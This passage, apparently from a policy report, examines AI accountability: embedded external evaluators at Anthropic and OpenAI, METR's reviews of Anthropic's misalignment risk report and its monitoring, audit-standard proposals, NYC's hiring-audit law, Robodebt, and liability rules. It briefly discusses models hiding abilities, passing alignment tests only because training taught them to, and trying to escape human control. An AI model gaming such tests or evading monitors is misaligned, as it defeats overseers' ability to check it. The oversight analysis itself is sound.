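Buolamwini and Gebru could test a finished product that anyone could buy. Companies developing the most advanced models also face risks before release, which outsiders cannot see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a model's final version therefore comes too late, as it would have in the Hugging Face incident. It also argues that the risk depends partly on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use. Apollo proposes that evaluators work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would gain from this, though the incident supports its point.

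Two companies adopted versions of the idea in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four organisations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
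| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team, with company equipment and desks | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Power to stop training or a release | None announced | None announced |

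These terms are considerably better than three people for six days. METR's agreement with Anthropic also lets it disclose whether the company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material, so readers can at least tell when something important is missing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

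Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the team's access but not its authority. A bank examiner works for a public body that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave. METR can say publicly that it thinks Anthropic is taking too great a risk, but Anthropic can continue despite the warning.

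Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access, since no law requires the company to grant it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together on earlier models. The report appeared two days before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but the institute could not require it to allow the test.

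### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's published reviews give a better idea of what such evaluators can achieve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment.

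METR's researchers examined this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

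METR agrees that the risk is low, but its reason is that the models are still limited. This is a little like agreeing that a dog is safe because it is still a puppy, when the owner had argued that it was well trained. METR's agreement holds only as long as the models remain limited, and developers are working hard to make them more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access, because they began their review before the October arrangement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions but could not independently confirm the evidence. For instance, they could not compare its description of the monitors with the monitors' logs. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they made only minor changes in response to its comments and changed none of their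 conclusions. That is to the company's credit, but outsiders would probably never have heard of a review it had vetoed.

Earlier reviews had somewhat different terms. For a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text of another Anthropic report and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. A company that knows an outside reviewer will check its redactions has less reason to remove embarrassing material and claim it did so for security.

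METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examined the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR had fuller access for this review, including a private version of the report and extensive other data that Anthropic had not published. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed already. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't prove that fuller access led to the disagreement. But judging whether a company has crossed its own threshold is the kind of work a forum needs an auditor to do, and METR could publish its view.

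### Who counts as independent

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems well placed to stay financially independent. It said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need fees from any one developer.

Critics worry more about auditors' social ties to the companies they audit. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would normally have a conflict of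 interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

Placing evaluators inside the company may strengthen such ties. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends, and so find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expected decisions about what to redact to be political and commercial.

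The criticism of METR's authority is clearly right. It is harder to tell whether social ties have softened its judgements. METR was blunt about Anthropic's evidence in its October review and disagreed with the company on an important point in its November review, which is some evidence against capture. But the effect of capture might be that nobody thought to ask certain questions, and two reports aren't enough to rule that out.

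Several participants in this debate have a commercial interest in it, because most people who know enough to judge auditors also hope to be hired as auditors. Chiodo audits AI companies, and Edwards directs a consultancy. Avani Desai, who criticises the White House accord described below, runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems. Strict accreditation rules would probably bring work to established assurance firms and might exclude small research groups such as METR. METR and Apollo benefit from the belief that only specialists with deep access can do the job. These interests don't make anyone's arguments wrong.

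### Borrowing from accountancy and aviation

Independent auditors still need something to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra would therefore like companies to publish more of the evidence, so that standards can develop in the open instead of depending on a few experts' private judgement.

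Miles Brundage, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues are more optimistic about auditing. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they propose giving outside experts deep and secure access to confidential information so that they can verify developers' safety claims and assess developers' practices against relevant standards. Because "audited" can mean very different things, they define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The co-authors include people from METR and Apollo.

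The levels would make audits easier to compare. A buyer could see at once that METR's October review, which relied on a document the company had written, offers much less assurance than an investigation with access to logs and staff. Someone would still have to decide whether an audit had reached the level its author claimed.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim, Sammy Martin and colleagues propose a permanent board for AI audit standards. They argue that publishing more standards may do harm, because companies can ignore them or choose among inconsistent ones, and because a fixed standard soon falls behind the technology. A board could keep revising audit methods, and would cover the whole development process as well as the finished model. The loose validation standard for DNA software supports their concern.

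Both proposals draw on older industries, which are instructive partly because of their mistakes. American listed companies have to publish audited accounts, but they choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and the following year it collapsed in an accounting scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring them, and created a public board to inspect their work. Companies still pay for their audits, but auditors now answer to the board as well as to the client.

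Aviation offers a closer parallel to embedded evaluators. The US regulator certifies aircraft but lets some manufacturers' employees carry out checks on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that Boeing employees in this role had sometimes failed to pass important information to the regulator. METR's staff are better placed because Anthropic does not employ them, but the aviation regulator had the power to ground the 737 MAX and did so.

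### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

American policy currently relies on a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

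Under the accord, developers should monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Internal teams should then deal with the problems found, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee the findings and the response. This resembles financial auditing, except that no public body inspects the auditors.

Desai objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). One developer could keep the promise with a thorough investigation, and another with a narrow review by a firm that helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent checks on the quality of their work, and reports that state what the assessor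 left out. Most of this is sensible, regardless of who profits from it. Stating what was left out would also cost little, and would help customers who might otherwise take a favourable report on one control as approval of the whole system.

A developer could ignore the accord without breaking the law, though it would be breaking its word. The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, which members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, is one attempt to create a legal duty. Goyal and colleagues cite it as a proposal to require audits of frontier AI companies. A statute could stop a developer from declining an audit that it expected to fail. But Desai's objection would apply more strongly to a statute, because companies that are legally required to get an independent audit will look for the cheapest one that qualifies.

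Neither measure is aimed at the benefits agency, whose fraud model is far from the frontier of AI capability. The claimant would be entitled to an audit of that model only under a law governing its use, like the one New York City has applied to hiring software since 2023.

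## A required audit in practice: New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city enacted the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Publishing the results was meant to help applicants avoid biased tools and push employers towards fairer ones.

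### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. Under DCWP's rules, software does this only if the employer:

- relies on its score, ranking or other simplified output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds

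According to the city's official guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers early screening of applicants but not searches of a CV bank for people who have not applied.

The same product can therefore be covered at one company and exempt at another. An employer that gives a CV score 40 per cent of the weight and two other criteria 30 per cent each has to commission an audit, but one that weights all three equally does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Applicants can't see the weights, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law has no formal procedure for challenging the employer's decision.

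A covered employer must publish a summary of its latest audit, including the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. At least ten business days before using such a tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. A general notice on its website is enough. The notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, such as disability law, but the employer need not offer everyone a human review.

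These duties fall on employers, even though most rent their tools from vendors. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. If it means one tool, a year of non-compliance would cost at most $547,500.

DCWP checks only whether the audit and notices exist. An applicant who thinks a tool discriminated against her has to complain to the city's Commission on Human Rights instead.

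### The impact ratio

The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor calculates this ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects members of the group by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
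| Women | 600 | 90 | 15% | 0.75 |

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio does not prove illegal discrimination. The tool in the table would have reached 0.80 if it had selected six more women, for a total of 96. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it allows the employer to publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

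Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) objects that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

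The ratio also doesn't measure how well a tool identifies people who can do the job. A tool that picked candidates at random would usually score close to 1.00. The required audit doesn't cover disability, age or pregnancy either, so an employer could still publish excellent results for a video-interview tool that marked down everyone with a speech impediment.

Missing data can also change the result. Suppose another 100 people applied for the job in the table without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 90 out of 700, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.64. If the tool selected them all instead, the ratio would rise to 1.36.

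Gerchick and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on the published audits, 83 per cent of which reported missing information about some applicants' race or sex. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent. DCWP forbids auditors from guessing the missing race or sex data.

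DCWP also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, this removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups.

### 391 employers, 18 reports

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes in total. The researchers checked the students' findings, then had the consumer group Consumer Reports email the employers to ask what the search had missed.

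| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the researchers drew it from a list to which they had added employers already known to have posted a report. It may therefore overstate how often employers in general publish these documents. But the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent later.

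The students found no report for 95 per cent of these employers, but this doesn't show that those employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have correctly decided that its tool is exempt, or may have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. It may also be using a covered tool without having heard of the law or while waiting for an auditor, or it may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Someone outside the company can't tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

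Employers may have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but people who worked for audit firms told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to risk a city fine instead. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool. Wright and colleagues say their data are consistent with employers hiding bad results but cannot prove it.

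In a longer search, Gerchick and colleagues found more reports, collecting 44 that covered 116 audits by November 2024. Of those audits, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because a single audit reports many ratios and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53 per cent.

They also found that some of the audits revealed very little about real hiring. In at least one, the auditor had used randomly generated numbers in place of applicants' scores. The rules allow such "test data" when an employer has too few real cases, and DCWP has set no requirements for it. Employers may also pool their data with that of other users of the same tool, so readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

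### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number at two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75 per cent of them never reached DCWP (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants who got through might still struggle, because DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool, which they are unlikely to know if they never received a notice.

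DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The 17 are unconfirmed, and several may involve the same company. DCWP had made little use of the city's technology office, which was available to help with technical questions.

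Timko and Schmidt describe DCWP's response to the audit in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

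Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their criticism is fair. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying when most test complaints are misdirected. DCWP had told the city council that it took an "education-first approach", but the Comptroller found that it had done little to educate employers or applicants either.

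Sources disagree on whether DCWP could have investigated without complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to start investigations. The Comptroller concluded that it could act on its own initiative but rarely did.

### Changes in 2026

DCWP's commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has a reputation for tough enforcement. By November 2026, ten months into his tenure, DCWP had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making was among its priorities, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for AI emphasises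 enforcing laws the city already has. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

Some states have borrowed parts of the city's law. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on it but requires detailed notices instead of audits. Connecticut also lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test that the city's law does not. In Illinois, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. That gives a forum a standard for judging the result, whereas New York City's law only requires employers to report it.

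### Discretion, enforcement and the metric

Employer discretion is probably the main reason so few reports appeared, since most of the employers that replied to Wright and colleagues considered themselves exempt. Weak enforcement better explains the 17 potential violations. Discretion does not explain them, because the companies involved had all published audits.

The two are hard to separate, though. Taxpayers also decide what to claim as a business expense, and many are careful because the tax office might ask for receipts. If DCWP had regularly asked employers how much weight they gave to a score, employers would have had less freedom to call their tools exempt. Wright and colleagues would prefer a definition that covers any tool that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would be much easier to enforce, but it would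 also cover some employers who barely look at the score.

Neither change would fix the metric. If every employer complied, applicants would have far more reports but still could not tell whether a tool picked good workers or screened out disabled ones. Jin and colleagues, who studied the weak standard for DNA software, cite New York's law as another case where an audit can meet the requirements and still be an incomplete assessment. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) work for an audit firm and built software to produce the required audits, but in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* they too report problems with the metrics, the data and the range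 of groups covered.

Defenders of the law can reply that it was a first attempt and that it created a market for audits and a public record. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit organisations among the published reports and released the results as an open dataset. Wright and colleagues criticise the law but think it is achieving some "first steps". They expect its main benefit to be that employers have to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them.

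This defence is reasonable, and the record has already been useful. The 32 companies that DCWP reviewed came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so without the published reports the Comptroller's staff would have had much less to check. But outsiders did most of the work of compiling the record. The city keeps no central register, some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, and six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing what they could. Requiring employers to file each report with DCWP would take little effort and improve the record. It would not show whether hiring has become fairer, because employers that consider themselves exempt would still have nothing to file.

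## Redress, penalties and the power to stop

New York's audit law may give an unsuccessful applicant a report to read, but it gives her no remedy. Redress means correcting a harm, compensating the person who suffered it, or both. To get it, the claimant in the benefits case would need five things from the agency:

- Notice. The agency tells her that it has stopped her payments, that software flagged her, and how she can object.
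- Reasons. It shows her the two wage returns that made her income appear to double.
- Review by someone with authority. A person who can overrule the flag looks at her file, ideally before her rent is due.
- Correction. The agency fixes her record and looks for other people whose employers changed payroll firms.
- Compensation. It pays the missing money, her late fees and perhaps something for the distress.

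Each depends on the ones before it. If she doesn't know why her payments stopped, she can't say what is wrong, and a reviewer who can't restart the payments can't fix it. Correction is the easiest for the agency to neglect, because she may stop complaining once her own money is back.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) note in *A relationship and not a thing* that the EU's data protection law already requires "meaningful information" about the logic behind automated decisions, though it never uses the phrase "right to explanation". Drivers have used that law in court to make the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola disclose data about the drivers' earnings, work assignments and suspensions.

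### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed on all five. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to recover supposed overpayments from people who had claimed benefits as far back as 2010. The scheme used a system of business rules and involved no machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry's description of the system as "extremely rigid".

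The main fault was in a rule called income averaging, by which Robodebt divided a person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, so Robodebt would assign her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 (a simplified rule), the system would calculate a debt of A$5,850, which would be false even if engineers had programmed the rule perfectly.

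The letters did not explain how the department had calculated a debt, and people had to prove the debt was wrong. Some needed payslips from further back than the tax office asks people to keep records.

According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals about benefits, rejected income averaging in many first-level decisions. Yet the Robodebt scheme continued for everyone else. It ended only after Victoria Legal Aid supported a test case in the Federal Court, which the government conceded in November 2019.

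The sums come mainly from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia's judgment on the first class-action settlement, and from *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page that the benefits agency Services Australia last updated in October 2026.

| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts the government unlawfully claimed | At least A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
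| Money it recovered | About A$751 million | About 381,000 |
| Payments under the first settlement, in 2022 | About A$112 million | Eligible members of the class action |
| Compensation under the second settlement, approved in June 2026 | A$475 million | About 125,000 registered claimants |

The government also refunded or cancelled the debts. The number of claimants in the last row comes from SBS, the Australian broadcaster, and is less than a third of the number of people who received unlawful debts. People who missed the registration deadline get nothing from the second settlement.

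In the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the lawyers proposed giving A$71.25 million of the A$475 million to the company that had funded the case. That would leave about A$403.6 million for the people who registered, or some A$3,200 each on average. Most people who had paid a false debt could take a fixed sum of between A$750 and A$1,750. Anyone seeking more would need an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 available for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia, Gordon Legal, the law firm that runs the scheme, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. It expects to start on the individually assessed payments in mid-2028, so someone who received a false debt in 2016 may wait twelve years to be paid.

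The victims got a second settlement because they learned more after the first. In 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence. Prime Minister Albanese quoted its finding of a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. The victims' lawyers had not seen much of the commission's evidence when they settled in 2021, and they used it to reopen the case. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the new settlement, listed misfeasance in public office among its subjects in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. This is a legal claim against officials who know they are acting unlawfully or do not care whether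 they are. The government settled without admitting liability.

In this case, a full account of what officials did led to more compensation. A victim who takes an early settlement may never find out what her claim was worth.

Robodebt also had several possible forums. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes Holmes's complaint that the ombudsman, the privacy regulator, the office overseeing government lawyers and the tribunal had all failed to hinder the scheme. Several of her 57 recommendations would strengthen these bodies. Officials would have a legal duty to help the ombudsman investigate, and the tribunal's successor would publish important first-level decisions so that one person's successful appeal could help others. Another recommendation would let independent experts examine the business rules behind automated decisions. Such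 a review would probably have exposed income averaging quickly, but it would help less with a learned model, which has no readable rules.

The consequences for individuals were limited. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but could penalise only those still in the public service. Holmes had recommended extending disciplinary declarations to former officials.

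### Who holds the forum to account?

The Robodebt victims needed a way to challenge the overseers as well as the department. Metcalf and colleagues centre their theory on this need. They add the public to Bovens's actor and forum as a third party, which can hold the forum to account by making demands on it, usually through the courts. Cooper and colleagues would instead place people harmed by a system inside the forum.

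A regulator that deals only with developers is likely to drift towards their view of what matters, partly because developers measure their own systems and choose what to report. Developers may also avoid studying a harm, since they can be liable for dangers they knew about. An outside party with a right to object could ask why an assessment left something out.

To sue in a US federal court, a person must normally show an injury that is "concrete and particularized" and has either happened or is imminent. A man arrested after a false face-recognition match can sue over his arrest, but he has no comparable way to challenge the biased photographs used to train the software, even though they put many other people at risk. When Black video creators claimed that YouTube's filters were discriminatory, the court dismissed their claims. Metcalf and colleagues argue that nobody could properly test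 the accusation without documentation of how the filters worked.

Metcalf and colleagues base their proposal for a better arrangement on American environmental law. A developer that needs a federal permit may have to assess its project's effects, and opponents can then sue the agency that accepted the assessment, arguing, for example, that it ignored an important effect or measured one badly. If a similar law covered the fraud model, a welfare group could challenge a regulator for accepting an assessment that never considered duplicate wage returns, before anyone lost their rent money. Metcalf and colleagues would also let the public see information about a system's purpose, limits and real performance, let researchers see assessments, and connect regulators more closely with the bodies that set technical standards.

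The argument that a third party is needed is convincing, but the record of environmental law is mixed. Opponents have used environmental lawsuits to delay useful projects, and an agency that properly considers a harm may still approve the project. In 2025 the US Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on environmental assessments, so the model is weaker than when Metcalf and colleagues proposed it. Lawsuits also need funding. Robodebt's victims had legal aid, and Holmes recommended that the government consider legal aid's role when it next considered funding.

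### Product liability in the EU

People who suffer certain kinds of harm from AI will soon find it easier to get compensation in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless. As Burnat and Davidson point out, the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused a kind of damage the law covers.

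Suppose an AI app recommends the wrong dose of insulin and a patient collapses. If she can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use

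If the claimant establishes a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules reduce the advantage a developer gains from being the only party with the records. They also cover faults introduced later by updates the developer controls. But a developer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

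The directive would probably not help the claimant, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped more people in her position by making fault claims under national law easier to prove. It would have provided for disclosure of evidence and a presumption linking the defendant's fault to what the AI system did. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. The claimant would have to rely on benefits law, data protection law and whatever her country's courts allow.

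### Two American lawsuits

The United States has no equivalent directive, so plaintiffs are testing older laws. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had talked extensively with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for some of those claims and was not prepared, at that stage, to rule that a chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms.

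The case may still have changed the company's conduct. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though it was also under pressure from regulators and the press. But no jury decided whether the product was defective, and the public did not get the explanation a trial might have produced.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who says employers using Workday's tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs, sued the vendor in 2023 for discrimination. Workday denies the allegation. In 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday might be liable as the employers' agent. This matters because New York City's audit law puts duties on employers and employment agencies rather than on software vendors. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other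 applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, without deciding whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

### How large a fine has to be

Lawsuits and fines can also protect people who will never go to court, if companies take more care to avoid being sued or fined. Suppose a vendor can prevent a violation by spending $2 million, and a regulator detects 10 per cent of violations. A $5 million fine would cost the vendor only $500,000 on average, because it would be caught one time in ten. For prevention to be cheaper, the fine has to exceed $2 million divided by 0.10, or $20 million.

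| Share of violations detected | Fine needed to outweigh $2 million |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than $2 million |
| 50% | More than $4 million |
| 10% | More than $20 million |
| 1% | More than $200 million |

The table assumes that the vendor is certain to commit the violation unless it pays for prevention. If the chance is only 50 per cent, the necessary fine doubles. Compensation and lost customers count towards the total, so the fine can be smaller if those are likely. The maximum penalty of $1 million under California's SB 53 would not outweigh a $2 million saving even if the attorney general detected every violation.

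A vendor with $5 million in assets cannot pay a $20 million fine, and courts may refuse to impose a penalty far out of proportion to the harm. Raising the detection rate is often more realistic than raising the fine. With a $5 million fine, the vendor in the example would prefer prevention once the regulator detected more than 40 per cent of violations. Fines are also a weak deterrent for public bodies, because taxpayers pay them, as they are paying for Robodebt.

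Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance, in which a vendor meets visible requirements while doing too little to prevent harm, extends this calculation. The vendor can influence the detection rate through how open it is, and its customer can influence it by monitoring the system. If the customer cannot easily switch supplier, evidence of a problem is less useful to it, so it monitors less. The vendor then faces less risk of a penalty and makes less effort. In simplified notation, the vendor's effort is

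*e* = *F* × (*H* + *A*)/*k*

where *F* is the size of the penalty, *H* is the vendor's exposure through its own openness and its customer's monitoring, *A* is the extra exposure from independent audits, and *k* measures how quickly the cost of effort rises. Effort stops increasing once it has eliminated the harm. Burnat and Davidson's illustrative example starts with a 60 per cent chance of harm if the vendor does nothing.

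| Setting | Vendor's effort | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch supplier, no independent audit | 0.23 | 37% |
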